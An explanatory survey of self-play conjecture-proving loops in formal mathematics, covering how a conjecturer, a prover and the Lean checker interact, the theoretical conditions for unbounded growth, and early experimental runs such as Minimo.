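# What self-play in formal mathematics shows about open-ended recursive self-improvement

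## Conjecture-proving loops and the claims they are used to test

A conjecture-proving loop is a method of training AI systems on mathematics. A model writes new mathematical statements, a model tries to prove them, a program checks every proof, and the system trains on the results and starts again. People supply the starting point, usually a collection of problems and a language model already trained on a good deal of mathematics, but they do not write or grade the new proofs. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) presented one of the best-known versions, the Self-play Theorem Prover. They wanted "an algorithm that can run and self-improve indefinitely without more data".

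That aim also matters outside theorem proving. Most language model training relies on text that people wrote or answers that people checked, and both are in limited supply. Formal mathematics is one of the easiest fields in which to try training without them, because grading is automatic and close to exact. A loop that stalls even under these conditions therefore counts against the general idea of a system that improves itself, but if a loop succeeds, it remains unclear how much the success depended on the grading.

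### Statements, proofs and the checker

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and trust the reader to fill in the obvious steps. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that does not extend this trust. Its users write both the statement and the proof in a formal language with exactly one reading, and the program checks the one against the other. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

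```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Everything before the `:=` sign is the formal statement that for any two propositions p and q, if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. The second line is the formal proof. It names the assumption that p and q hold `h`, takes the right half of `h` (q) and the left half (p), and joins them in that order. If the writer forgot to swap the halves, the second line would prove "p and q" instead of "q and p", and Lean would reject it.

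The checker is the part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs. In Lean, it is a small program called the kernel, which only checks proofs, according to Lean's reference manual. People seldom write proofs as bare as the one above. They usually call tactics, which are commands that search for a proof or simplify an expression. A tactic can contain bugs, but the kernel limits the harm by checking whatever the tactic produces.

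Lean's introductory tutorial distinguishes between using a computer to find a proof and using one to verify a proof. Conjecture-proving loops rely on verification taking less computation than search. A model may need thousands of attempts to find a proof, but the failed attempts don't affect whether Lean accepts a correct one. Dong and Ma gave Lean at most 200 seconds to check each attempt.

An accepted proof does not show that the statement was worth proving, or that it means what its writer intended. If the proof checker rejects a thousand attempts to prove a statement, the statement may be false or merely hard to prove.

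### One round of the loop

Suppose a loop has ten target problems, statements that people picked as the measure of progress, and has proved four of them so far. The round begins with the conjecturer, the role that writes new statements. In Dong and Ma's design the conjecturer receives a theorem that the system has already proved, the proof, and one lemma (a smaller theorem) used in that proof, and it writes a related statement. Say it writes six, as many as there are unproved target problems, so that invented and given statements get equal effort. The prover, the role that looks for proofs, now makes 32 independent attempts at each of these twelve statements. That comes to 384 attempts, of which the checker accepts 72:

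| Statement | Accepted, out of 32 | Pass rate | Does the prover train on the proofs? | Does the conjecturer train on the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture A | 32 | 100% | No, too easy | No |
| Conjecture B | 20 | 63% | No, too easy | No |
| Conjecture C | 12 | 38% | Yes | No |
| Conjecture D | 6 | 19% | Yes | Yes |
| Conjecture E | 1 | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Conjecture F | 0 | 0% | There are none | No |
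| One target problem | 1 | 3% | Yes | Not its own work |
| Five other target problems | 0 | 0% | There are none | Not its own work |

The counts are invented, but the cut-offs are Dong and Ma's. The prover trains on accepted proofs of statements with a pass rate below one half, here 20 proofs. The conjecturer trains on its own statements that the prover could only just prove, those with a pass rate above zero and no higher than one quarter. Before it trains on conjectures D and E, their accepted proofs must also use the lemma that the conjecturer started from, and a filter removes statements that are long compared with their shortest proof, a sign of padding. The training weights favour conjectures that resemble the target problems still unproved, to keep the conjecturer from settling on one narrow topic.

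The pass rate estimates a quantity that *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) defines as the probability that the prover, given the statement, produces a correct proof. Thirty-two attempts give a rather coarse estimate. A statement that the prover can prove on average once in fifty tries will have a pass rate of zero about half the time, and the loop will then treat it the same way as a false one.

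The conjectures should get harder over time because the cut-offs stay fixed while the prover improves. After training, the prover may prove Conjecture D in 60% of its attempts, and statements like D then earn the conjecturer no reward. To keep earning reward, the conjecturer has to write harder statements.

Three conjectures from the last round of Dong and Ma's Lean run illustrate the level of difficulty. From the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, the conjecturer produced the claim that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is harder but can be proved by the same method of multiplying out. From the sum of one particular geometric series, it produced the general formula, with a variable in place of √5/4. The third conjecture was that a certain remainder is at most 1, which is true and provable but too weak to include in a textbook, because the remainder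 is always 0.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, changed the design in two ways. Their conjecturer starts from an unsolved target problem and tries to write a simpler, related statement. They also added a third role, the Guide, which scores each conjecture for relevance to the target problem and clean wording. Unlike the checker, the Guide is a prompted model whose scores can be wrong. The conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score. The difficulty score is one minus the pass rate, except that it is zero if no attempt succeeded or if the statement was among the easiest 30% of its batch. Conjecture E would earn 0.97 for difficulty, but if the Guide gave it 0.1 for convoluted wording, its reward would be about 0.1.

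### Expert iteration, and what Go gets for free

A conjecture-proving loop without the conjecturer is expert iteration. The term comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), where the expert is a search through possible moves in a game and the apprentice is a neural network that learns to imitate it. The improved network then guides the next search. In theorem proving, the term refers to a simpler routine in which a model samples many proofs for a fixed list of statements, is retrained on the proofs that the checker accepts, and repeats the process.

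Expert iteration can improve a prover, but only if the prover finds proofs to learn from. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu, Han and colleagues ran it for eight rounds on about 25,000 theorems from Lean's mathematical library. The success rate of a single proof search on library theorems held back from training rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. In the table above, however, five of the six unproved target problems gave the prover nothing to learn from. Dong and Ma point to an earlier expert-iteration system in which 98.5% of the computation yielded no successful proof.

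Programs that learned board games by playing against themselves did not have this problem. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which started with random moves and the rules of each game and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. The rules determined who had won, and because these games have two players, the program could play against itself and always face an opponent of about its own strength.

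Nagashima (2019), in *Designing Game of Theorems*, compared theorem proving with Go and noted that mathematics has a score but no opponent. Suppose a prover trains on a hundred known theorems and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), which was unproven at the time. It will learn to prove the hundred theorems and then stop improving, because no small improvement makes a visible difference on the conjecture. Nagashima therefore proposed treating conjecturing and proving as a single problem and letting rival provers set each other the intermediate statements. Polu and colleagues similarly argued that self-play mainly provides a curriculum, a supply of tasks that get harder as the learner gets better. They suggested that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to generating the right statements, though they wrote some of their own statements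 by hand.

The conjecturer is meant to supply that curriculum, but it is an imperfect substitute for an opponent. As Chen and Li stress, the conjecturer and prover cooperate, whereas players in a game compete. An opponent in Go wins by finding real weaknesses, so its moves are relevant. Nothing similar pushes a conjecturer toward statements that matter, so designers have to add that pressure. This is why Dong and Ma need a filter for padding and Bailey and colleagues need a Guide.

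### Recursive self-improvement

Improvement is recursive when each gain also makes the system better at achieving the next one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1966, Good argued that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them in designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one. He called the outcome an intelligence explosion.

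Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) turned the idea into a precise but theoretical design. A Gödel machine contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware and its measure of success. It searches for a rewrite of its code together with a proof that making the rewrite now would bring more success than leaving the code alone, and it makes the change when it finds both. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, so one rewrite can make later ones easier to find. Leaving the code alone includes the option of waiting for a better rewrite, which keeps the machine from accepting the first small improvement it finds. The machine must pass over any useful change that it cannot prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time.

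Gödel machines and conjecture-proving loops both search for proofs and accept only valid ones, but the comparison is somewhat misleading. A Gödel machine changes its own code when it proves a relevant theorem about that code, whereas the Self-play Theorem Prover gains a training example when it proves an inequality.

Chen and colleagues draw their main distinction between improvement against a fixed, external evaluator and improvement in which the system also alters the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Self-play in Go is of the first kind. The network got better, but, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents*, the learning algorithm stayed as its human designers had made it. Conjecture-proving loops are mostly of the first kind too, since the checker, the target problems, the cut-offs and the training algorithm all stay fixed. The exception is the conjecturer, which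 learns and is part of the machinery of improvement because it makes the prover's training material. This is probably the best case for treating the loops as a small instance of recursion, but it is only as strong as the evidence that a better conjecturer makes the prover improve faster.

Zhang and colleagues went further and built agents that can edit the code they use to edit themselves. But they kept the underlying language model and the evaluation fixed, and they do not claim that their results establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a second survey with the same main title, caution that repeated optimisation is not by itself recursive improvement; a system can improve many times without becoming better at improving itself.

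### Open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended, from an observer's standpoint, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. In the formal version, the observer tries to predict the system's output. The error in predicting the item at time T after seeing everything up to an earlier time t is ℓ(t, T), and E is the average over chance.

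- Novelty: for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Whatever the observer has learned so far, something less predictable is on its way.
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes the item at T easier to predict.

A television showing random static does not meet the novelty criterion, because the observer soon learns the statistical pattern of the noise and has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels does not meet the learnability criterion, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, as a narrow but open-ended system. It meets both criteria for human observers because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from.

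They also distinguish systems that stay open-ended forever from those that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. Their example of the second kind is AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world and whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Every experiment ends, so experiments alone can demonstrate only the second kind.

Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" for systems with no fixed external anchor, which excludes any loop with an unchanging checker. Such a loop could still qualify under the definition of Hughes and colleagues, depending on the statements it produces.

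### Five claims of rising strength

People who cite these loops as evidence for self-improvement can mean different things by that term, and evidence for the weaker claims gives little support to the stronger ones.

1. The loop gains without new human solutions. It proves target problems that were out of its reach before, and nobody adds proofs along the way. People still contribute a great deal at the outset. Dong and Ma's Lean run began from a model already trained on formal proofs, and from some 89,000 statements, mostly translations of problems in ordinary language. The fair comparison is with expert iteration from the same model and with the same number of attempts.

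2. The gains do not stall. Bailey and colleagues write of self-play methods that "in principle, nothing bounds their learning", and add at once that the existing ones for language models level off in practice. Only long runs bear on this claim, and even they leave room for doubt, since a curve that is still rising after fifty rounds may flatten at sixty.

3. The tasks stay new and worth solving. A loop could satisfy the second claim cheaply by proving ever longer sums. Chen and Li mention increasingly complex arithmetic as a way for the stock of proved theorems to grow without becoming any more fundamental. The natural observer here is a mathematician. Failing that, one can ask whether training on the invented statements helps the prover with target problems that it did not invent.

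4. Each gain makes later gains easier. This is where improvement becomes recursive, and steady progress is not enough. The gains that Polu and colleagues measured on library theorems followed a roughly logarithmic curve, so each further step of the same size took several times as many rounds. A recursive loop should show the reverse, with the number of attempts needed for the next target problem of similar difficulty falling as the run goes on.

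5. The same happens without a checker. Most of the work that people would like a self-improving system to do, AI research included, has no program that can certify a result. A judge or an experiment has to stand in, and either can be wrong. An error that slips through then becomes training data for the next round. A loop could satisfy all four of the earlier claims in Lean and still fail this one.

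## Mathematical arguments about whether such a loop can grow without limit

Training runs end, so only a proof could show that a self-play loop will never stall, and only if the proof's assumptions hold for a real prover. Chen and Li give what they believe is the first theoretical analysis of self-play for theorem proving. It gives conditions under which the number of provable theorems grows exponentially from round to round without new human proofs.

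### A graph of theorems

Chen and Li treat mathematics as a network in which each point is a theorem of a formal language such as Lean, and links join theorems that are about equally hard. They define difficulty relative to a class of provers, such as all the models that could be trained from a certain neural network. Two theorems can be linked only if, for every prover in the class, their success rates (the probabilities that pass rates estimate) are within a set margin of each other. Earlier graphs of mathematics instead recorded which statements follow from which.

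A deliberately trivial example is the set of true sums that begin with 1, such as 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. One can append "+ 1", "+ 2" or "+ 3" or drop the last term, then correct the total. Every sum except the shortest therefore has four neighbours, and the network branches like a tree.

The growth theorem needs five assumptions:

- Starting stock: the loop can draw theorems at random from an initial collection whose proofs it already has.
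- Training: given enough theorems with known proofs, drawn from any one distribution, training produces a prover with a success rate of at least p on all but a fraction ε of that distribution. Here p is a fixed number, say one half.
- Continuity: for every prover in the class, the success rates of neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2.
- Access: given a theorem, the loop can list its neighbours.
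- Connectivity: the network is infinite and in one piece, each theorem has finitely many neighbours, and every finite set of theorems has plenty of links leading out of it.

"Plenty" means that there is one constant κ such that κ·|∂A| ≥ deg(A) for every finite set A. Here deg(A) is the number of neighbours each member of A has, added up over all members, and |∂A| is the number of links from A to the rest of the network. Since deg(A) counts the link-ends at members of A, κ = 2 means that at least half of those ends belong to links that lead out of A. The sums meet this condition because their network is a tree. A set of m sums has about 4m link-ends, and at most m − 1 links can run inside it. Those links use up at most 2m − 2 ends, so about half or more of the ends belong to links that lead out.

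The conjecturer in this model takes a random walk, moving from each theorem to a random neighbour. (Some neighbours may be likelier than others, as long as each link has the same weight in both directions.) Suppose p is one half and the prover has just trained on the current batch, and now proves nearly every theorem in it at least half the time. By continuity, it proves a neighbour of such a theorem at least a quarter of the time, so about four attempts will yield a proof that the checker accepts. The loop discards any neighbour with a success rate below a quarter, and the others form the next batch. Retraining then raises the success rate on the new batch from a quarter back to a half, and the conjecturer can take another step. Without retraining, two steps might reduce the success rate to zero.

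### The growth rate and its price

After t rounds, the number of theorems that the prover can prove with a success rate of at least p is no smaller than a constant times

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t).

The constant depends on the starting stock and the network. The fraction reflects two opposing effects on what one might call the effective number of theorems in a batch. This number is N if the batch is spread evenly over N theorems with equally many neighbours, and small if most of the weight is on a few theorems. One step of the random walk multiplies it by at least 1/(1 − 1/(2κ²))², because so many links lead outwards. Discarding the failures can then reduce it, at worst multiplying it by (1 − ε)².

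For κ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the fraction is 0.95/0.875, or about 1.086, and its square is about 1.18. The guaranteed number of provable theorems therefore grows by about 18% per round. It doubles in about four rounds and reaches about 3,700 times its starting value after fifty.

These figures are sensitive to κ. With the same ε and κ = 3, growth falls to 1.2% per round and doubling takes about 59 rounds. At κ = 4 the formula no longer guarantees any growth. The guarantee requires ε to stay below 1/(2κ²), and the number of training examples needed rises with 1/ε². For a network with κ = 10, the prover would have to fail on fewer than one theorem in 200.

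The loop also needs more starting samples as it grows. Each theorem in the batch of round t comes from a chain of t random steps that began in the starting stock. In the worst case, a fraction ε of the chains breaks in each round, so one surviving chain requires (1/(1 − ε))^t starts. With ε = 0.05, that is 1.7 starts for ten rounds, 13 for fifty and 169 for a hundred. The number of starts required therefore also grows exponentially, though more slowly than the number of theorems. Since the loop can start many chains from the same theorem, the extra starts require more computation but no new human material.

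The guarantee is also probabilistic. If training fails with probability δ in each round, the formula holds at round t with probability at least 1 − (t + 1)δ. For δ = 0.001, this bound reaches zero after a thousand rounds. A smaller δ requires only a modestly larger training set, because the set grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, but someone has to choose δ beforehand. Chen and Li thus prove growth over any number of rounds fixed in advance, which is slightly weaker than growth forever.

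### Why a line of theorems is excluded

Suppose that theorems formed an endless line, each linked to one neighbour on either side. A stretch of m theorems has 2m link-ends, but only two of them lead out of the stretch, so κ would have to be at least m. Since m can be arbitrarily large, no constant κ is large enough, and the theorem does not apply.

Growth on a line would be slow in any case. At most 2t + 1 theorems lie within t steps of the starting theorem, and a random walk doubles back so often that after t steps it is typically only about √t steps from where it started.

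Chen and Li illustrate neighbouring theorems with an example that has nearly this shape. Each theorem states that, in a certain finite group, the equation gᶻ = h has a solution z, where g is fixed and h varies. The proof is the exponent z. Multiplying h by g gives a neighbouring theorem whose exponent is one larger, so a prover that can prove one theorem can prove the next by undoing the multiplication and adding 1. Continuity and access are plausible here, but the theorems form a closed ring, which violates connectivity. Although each step is easy, a loop would have to move around the ring one exponent at a time, and for the groups used in cryptography the ring is far too long for any computer to go round.

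### How realistic the assumptions are

The proof depends mostly on the continuity assumption. Ordinary learning theory supports the training assumption, under which the prover is tested on the same kind of theorem that it trained on. But as Chen and Li point out, the theory gives no reason to expect success one step beyond that. The proof assumes that the prover generalises a little beyond its training in every round, and then shows that these small steps add up.

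Statements with similar wording can differ greatly in how hard they are to prove. The equation x² + y² = z² has a solution in positive whole numbers, which can be proved in one line by checking 3, 4 and 5. Proving that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has none for any n above 2 took mathematicians more than 350 years. The framework allows for this by leaving such pairs unlinked, but every missing link makes connectivity harder to satisfy.

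The assumptions are also in tension. Continuity must hold for every prover in the class, so a single prover that has memorised the proof of theorem x but cannot prove theorem y rules out a link between x and y. A more flexible class of models makes the training assumption more believable but leaves fewer links. Chen and Li do not estimate κ for any real prover, so it is an open question whether any class of language models satisfies all the assumptions at once.

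The training assumption is stronger than it looks. The number of examples it requires depends on the class of provers and on ε, but not on how long the loop has been running, so a prover of fixed size, trained on a batch of fixed size, must eventually handle exponentially many theorems. This is plausible for sums, because one method works for all of them, but much less plausible if new areas of mathematics keep requiring new ideas, since a model of fixed size would presumably run out of capacity.

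The model also idealises access to theorems. Every point in the network is a theorem, so the random walk never reaches a false statement, whereas a real conjecturer has no list of neighbouring theorems and wastes effort on false statements.

Chen and Li list two other simplifications as limitations, and both probably make the model too pessimistic. Its conjecturer does not adapt to the current prover, and it derives each new theorem from a single old one. A mathematician who knows that X implies Y and that Y implies Z can conclude that X implies Z, but the network has no natural way to represent a step that combines two theorems.

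Because the conjecturer never changes, it takes the same kind of random step in round fifty as in round one, and the batch moves outwards by at most one link per round. The number of theorems grows exponentially because the network branches, while no part of the system becomes better at improving. So even if all five assumptions hold, the theorem supports the claim that gains need not stall, but not the claim that each gain makes later gains easier.

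### Many theorems or deep ones

The sums satisfy connectivity with κ = 2, and continuity is plausible for them because a single Lean tactic can evaluate sums of almost any length. A loop that only appended terms could therefore achieve the full 18% growth per round. The theorem measures growth by the number of provable statements, regardless of their depth or usefulness, and real conjecturers tend to produce padded statements.

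Chen and Li respond with a measure of diversity, which counts the theorems within a small number of links, τ, of something the prover can already prove. They interpret these as the theorems the prover could settle in τ steps of reasoning when asked. If one prover knows six theorems from a single cluster and another knows six spread over two clusters, the second has more theorems within reach.

To turn this into a training goal, they score a batch D by letting the random walk run for τ steps from it and measuring how widely the result is spread:

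Div(D) = 1 / Σₓ (D_τ(x)² / π(x)).

Here D_τ(x) is the probability that the walk ends at theorem x, and π(x) is a weight that, in the simplest case, is proportional to the number of x's neighbours. The score is again the effective number of theorems, taken τ steps ahead. A high score guarantees that a prover trained successfully on the batch has many theorems within reach.

The improved conjecturer chooses among neighbours by comparing where τ-step walks from each would end up, and gives less weight to neighbours whose walks overlap. Suppose there are four clusters of 100 theorems. Each theorem is linked to every other theorem in its cluster and to one theorem in each of the other three clusters. Only three of its 102 links lead out of the cluster, so a plain random walk leaves about once in 34 steps. The 99 neighbours inside the cluster lead to much the same places, so the improved conjecturer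 gives all of them together about as much weight as one outside neighbour. It therefore leaves the cluster in roughly three steps out of four.

Chen and Li prove that this speeds up exploration for a special family of clustered networks and think it plausible for others. The measure is most useful where clusters are poorly connected, but the growth theorem does not apply there. Where connectivity holds, every finite set of theorems already has many others within reach, so the number of theorems and their diversity rise together. The sums would then count as diverse too. The measure helps a loop that is stuck, but it does not identify which theorems are fruitful.

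In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) define open-endedness by everything that a finite set of basic operations can produce when combined. A formal system meets the infinite part of that definition easily, since a few rules yield endlessly many theorems. Their stricter test of progress is whether the system finds a smaller, more reusable set of building blocks while the things it can build become more varied and deeper. A series of ever longer sums would fail this test because no sum in it is useful for anything else, whereas a lemma that shortens a hundred other proofs would pass. Momennejad and Raileanu do not apply the idea to theorem proving, and no growth theorem exists for it.

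### What a closed system needs

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks a broader question, namely how a system that receives nothing from outside could keep improving. He imagines an agent inside a closed system and an observer outside who measures its performance but cannot pass the result back in. The agent has to learn from a substitute signal within the system. Schaul argues that it can master any ability the observer cares about if three conditions hold:

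- The feedback is informative enough to learn from and stays aligned with what the observer wants.
- The agent's experience keeps covering everything the observer cares about.
- The agent has enough capacity and computing resources.

Schaul argues informally, in a position paper. He mostly sets capacity aside, on the grounds that computing power keeps growing, and treats feedback and coverage as the lasting difficulties. Good feedback does not guarantee coverage, because even a signal that ranks the best behaviour highest does not help if the agent never tries that behaviour.

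His worked example is a conjecture-proving loop. The system combines Lean with a fixed collection of theorems and conjectures and a growing store of lemmas that the agent invents. The agent earns one point for each new accepted proof of a statement in the fixed collection. The observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was unproved when Schaul wrote. In a footnote, Schaul concedes that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem.

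The checker's verdict on a proof is highly reliable, but an agent can still collect points for a long time without getting closer to what the observer wants, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The verdict can also carry too little information, as when every attempt to prove a statement fails.

Chen and Li's assumptions can be read as exact versions of Schaul's conditions. Continuity ensures that the next theorem is within reach often enough for the prover to learn from the checker's verdicts. Connectivity is a strong form of coverage, and the training assumption supplies capacity. Their theorem shows that the conditions are sufficient for growth in one idealised case, but only for growth in the number of theorems.

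Outside mathematics, Schaul proposes replacing the checker with many narrow "language games", each with its own scoring rule, because he thinks a reliable score is easier to design for a narrow task than for language as a whole. Proving a given statement in Lean is one such game. An agent could also invent its own games, but he notes that the larger game of choosing which ones to play has no well-defined score. A conjecturer has the same problem because the checker does not score its choice of statements.

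### Zenil's argument for decline

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about a different kind of loop, in which each generative model trains on a mixture of its predecessor's output and authentic data from the world. Zenil argues that as the share of authentic data in round t, αₜ, approaches zero, the models' output becomes less varied and drifts away from the truth.

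The loss of variety comes from finite samples. Suppose one kind of sentence makes up a thousandth of a model's output and the next model trains on 1,000 samples. The training set has a 37% chance of containing no such sentence. If it contains none, a successor that closely reproduces its training data will stop producing that kind of sentence, and later models have no way to recover it.

The loss of truth comes from accumulated error. Zenil follows the average μₜ of some feature of the model's output, whose true value is μ:

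μₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)μₜ + αₜμ + noise.

The middle term pulls the model back towards the truth. If authentic data always makes up a tenth of the mixture, the variance of the error levels off at about five times the variance that the noise adds in one round. Without authentic data, the model drifts because the errors add up, and after 100 rounds the variance is 100 times that of a single round.

Zenil argues that AlphaZero, the board-game program that learned from self-play alone, is not a counterexample to his impossibility results, because the rules of the game give a perfect signal of who won. He limits the results to systems whose ground truth is not "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment", which exempts any loop with a proof checker. A loop that relies on a learned judge is not exempt, because the judge can decline in the same way as the model it scores. Nor is a loop that relies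 on a fixed but crude test, because the model will learn to exploit it.

The exemption seems right for drift but too generous for the loss of variety. A checker keeps false proofs out of the training data however long the loop runs, but it can't bring back proofs that are missing. If a rare style of proof happens to be absent from one round's accepted proofs, training on the rest can make that style rarer still. So a loop in Lean could keep producing correct proofs while their variety shrinks, which is the failure that Schaul's coverage condition is meant to exclude. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly real models decline without an external signal.

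### Whether deduction yields anything new

A more basic objection to closed loops is that every theorem follows from the axioms, so a system that only deduces may seem unable to learn anything new. Classical information theory appears to support this objection. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can eventually print every theorem of a formal system by listing all its proofs, so by this standard all of provable mathematics contains hardly more information than the axioms and rules.

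In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the paradox to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. A theorem gives such an observer no new information. But an observer with limited time cannot, in practice, obtain a consequence that would take a million years to work out, even if the axioms fully determine it.

They therefore define information relative to a time limit T. Of all the programs that can model some data within that limit, they pick the one that minimizes the combined length of the program and the data encoded with its help. The length of the program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can learn. The length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that still looks random to that observer.

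Computation can increase either quantity. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. To an observer with limited computing power, nearly all of that string is new, but it contains no pattern the observer could learn. Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict three cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off by a simple local rule. The programs for the three rules are almost identical and take the same amount of computation to run. Each model saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The models soon learned all they could about rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving on rule 54 as they received more computing power, because that rule produces patterns that are complicated but partly predictable.

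A conjecture-proving loop can fail in the same two ways, by generating sums that the prover has already mastered or statements on which it can make no progress. It needs the equivalent of rule 54, conjectures that the prover can still learn from. Even that would not guarantee valuable mathematics, since Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, not whether the structure helps with a particular task.

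The checker's contribution can be measured in bits of information. Its verdict follows from the proof and the rules, so a prover with unlimited computation could compute it beforehand. A real prover produces attempts without establishing which are correct, so the verdicts add information. If one attempt in 32 succeeds, identifying it provides five bits (log₂ 32). If every attempt succeeds, the verdicts add no information, and if none does, there is no proof to learn from. This fits the practice of training on statements with low but non-zero pass rates. After training, the prover may find in one attempt a proof that used to take thirty, even though the theorem always followed from the axioms.

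Zenil similarly distinguishes predicting a program's output from running the program. On this point, he agrees with the defenders of self-play more than his paper's title suggests.

### Incompleteness and undecidability

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that every consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list has statements with neither a proof nor a refutation in that system. People sometimes take this to show that a machine confined to a formal system must eventually stop making progress.

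Gregory Chaitin proved a related result, which Finzi and colleagues use for another purpose. For any such system there is a number L, often no more than a few thousand, such that no proof in the system shows that a particular string of digits has a Kolmogorov complexity above L, although almost all strings do. Infinitely many true statements therefore have no proof in the system, and no amount of training in Lean will produce a proof of such a statement from Lean's fixed axioms.

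This restricts which truths a loop can reach, but there are still infinitely many provable theorems, and Chen and Li's network contains only those. An unprovable conjecture gets a pass rate of zero, just as a false one does, and the loop moves on to other conjectures.

A loop could prove more by adopting new axioms, but the checker would then offer less protection, because it can confirm only that a proof follows from the axioms, not that the axioms are true. If the loop added an axiom that contradicted the others, every statement would become provable and the pass rate would be meaningless. A loop that could choose its own axioms would be changing its own standard of success. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all the papers in their survey avoid this step.

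Undecidability has a more practical effect on a loop, because no program can determine for every statement in a system of this kind whether it has a proof. After 32 failed attempts to prove a statement, or 32,000, the loop has no general way to determine whether another attempt could succeed.

Connectivity also guarantees little about how soon a particular theorem will be reached. Suppose a network contained all the theorems of such a system, a program could list each theorem's neighbours, and one could calculate from a theorem's length the maximum number of links between it and the starting stock. One could then decide whether any statement was provable by exploring the network to that distance and checking whether the statement turned up. No program can decide provability, so no such calculation exists. Every theorem lies at a finite distance, but some must lie extremely far away for their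 length. The number of proved theorems could therefore double every four rounds while a given target problem stayed out of reach for longer than anyone could wait.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) extends undecidability to self-improvement, showing that no general procedure can determine whether a program's change to itself is an improvement. This rules out a universal test applied in advance, but a system can still try a change and measure the outcome, as conjecture-proving loops do, or prove that a particular change is beneficial, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would.

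### What is left to measurement

None of these results rules out unlimited growth in a loop with a checker. The one theorem that guarantees growth depends on quantities that mathematics alone does not determine. The value of κ, the fraction ε on which training fails, and the size at which a model can no longer absorb new methods are all facts about real provers, and κ also depends on which theorems those provers treat as similar. The framework also does not define the value of a theorem.

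Experiments can narrow this down, but their results are hard to interpret. If a loop stalls, at least one of the assumptions fails for it or ε is too large for its κ, but we can't tell which from the stall alone. Slow growth can also look like a stall. At κ = 3 and ε = 0.05, the guaranteed number of provable theorems rises by only 80% in fifty rounds. If few of the new theorems are target problems, the measured curve will look flat even though the loop is still finding new theorems in every round.

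## Long training runs and how far they got

Published conjecture-proving loops have grown from five rounds in 2024 to more than 200 in 2026. The early runs started from a model given only axioms, while later ones started from models already trained on large collections of formal proofs. The aim has also shifted from testing whether a loop could get started to testing how long it can continue.

### Runs that start from axioms alone

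*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that received the axioms of one small domain (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory) and no human theorems, proofs or text. Its language model started with random weights, so it could not write well-formed statements on its own. At each step, a separate program listed the continuations that could still lead to a well-formed statement, and the model chose among them. In each of five rounds, Minimo wrote 200 conjectures and searched for a proof of each, with a limit of 1,000 search steps.

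Minimo proved only 10–20% of the conjectures in an early batch, which left little to learn from. It therefore also learned from failed searches, using a technique called hindsight relabelling. A search that fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and Minimo keeps that statement and its proof as training data. Without this technique, the conjecturer settled on easy statements in all three domains.

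Between the first round and the last, Minimo's longest proof grew from 4 steps to 9 in group theory, from 5 to 11 in logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. Minimo also proved a growing share of 45 human theorems it never trained on, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all n and m, which takes induction on the right variable. So a self-play loop can improve without any human solutions, at least on this tiny scale.

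The conjectures got harder mostly by getting longer. In group theory, the one with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the identity element, and multiplying by it changes nothing, so both sides equal e. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of lemmas. Minimo had to prove every statement from the axioms, and a proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer. The prover's gains were also shrinking by the last rounds.

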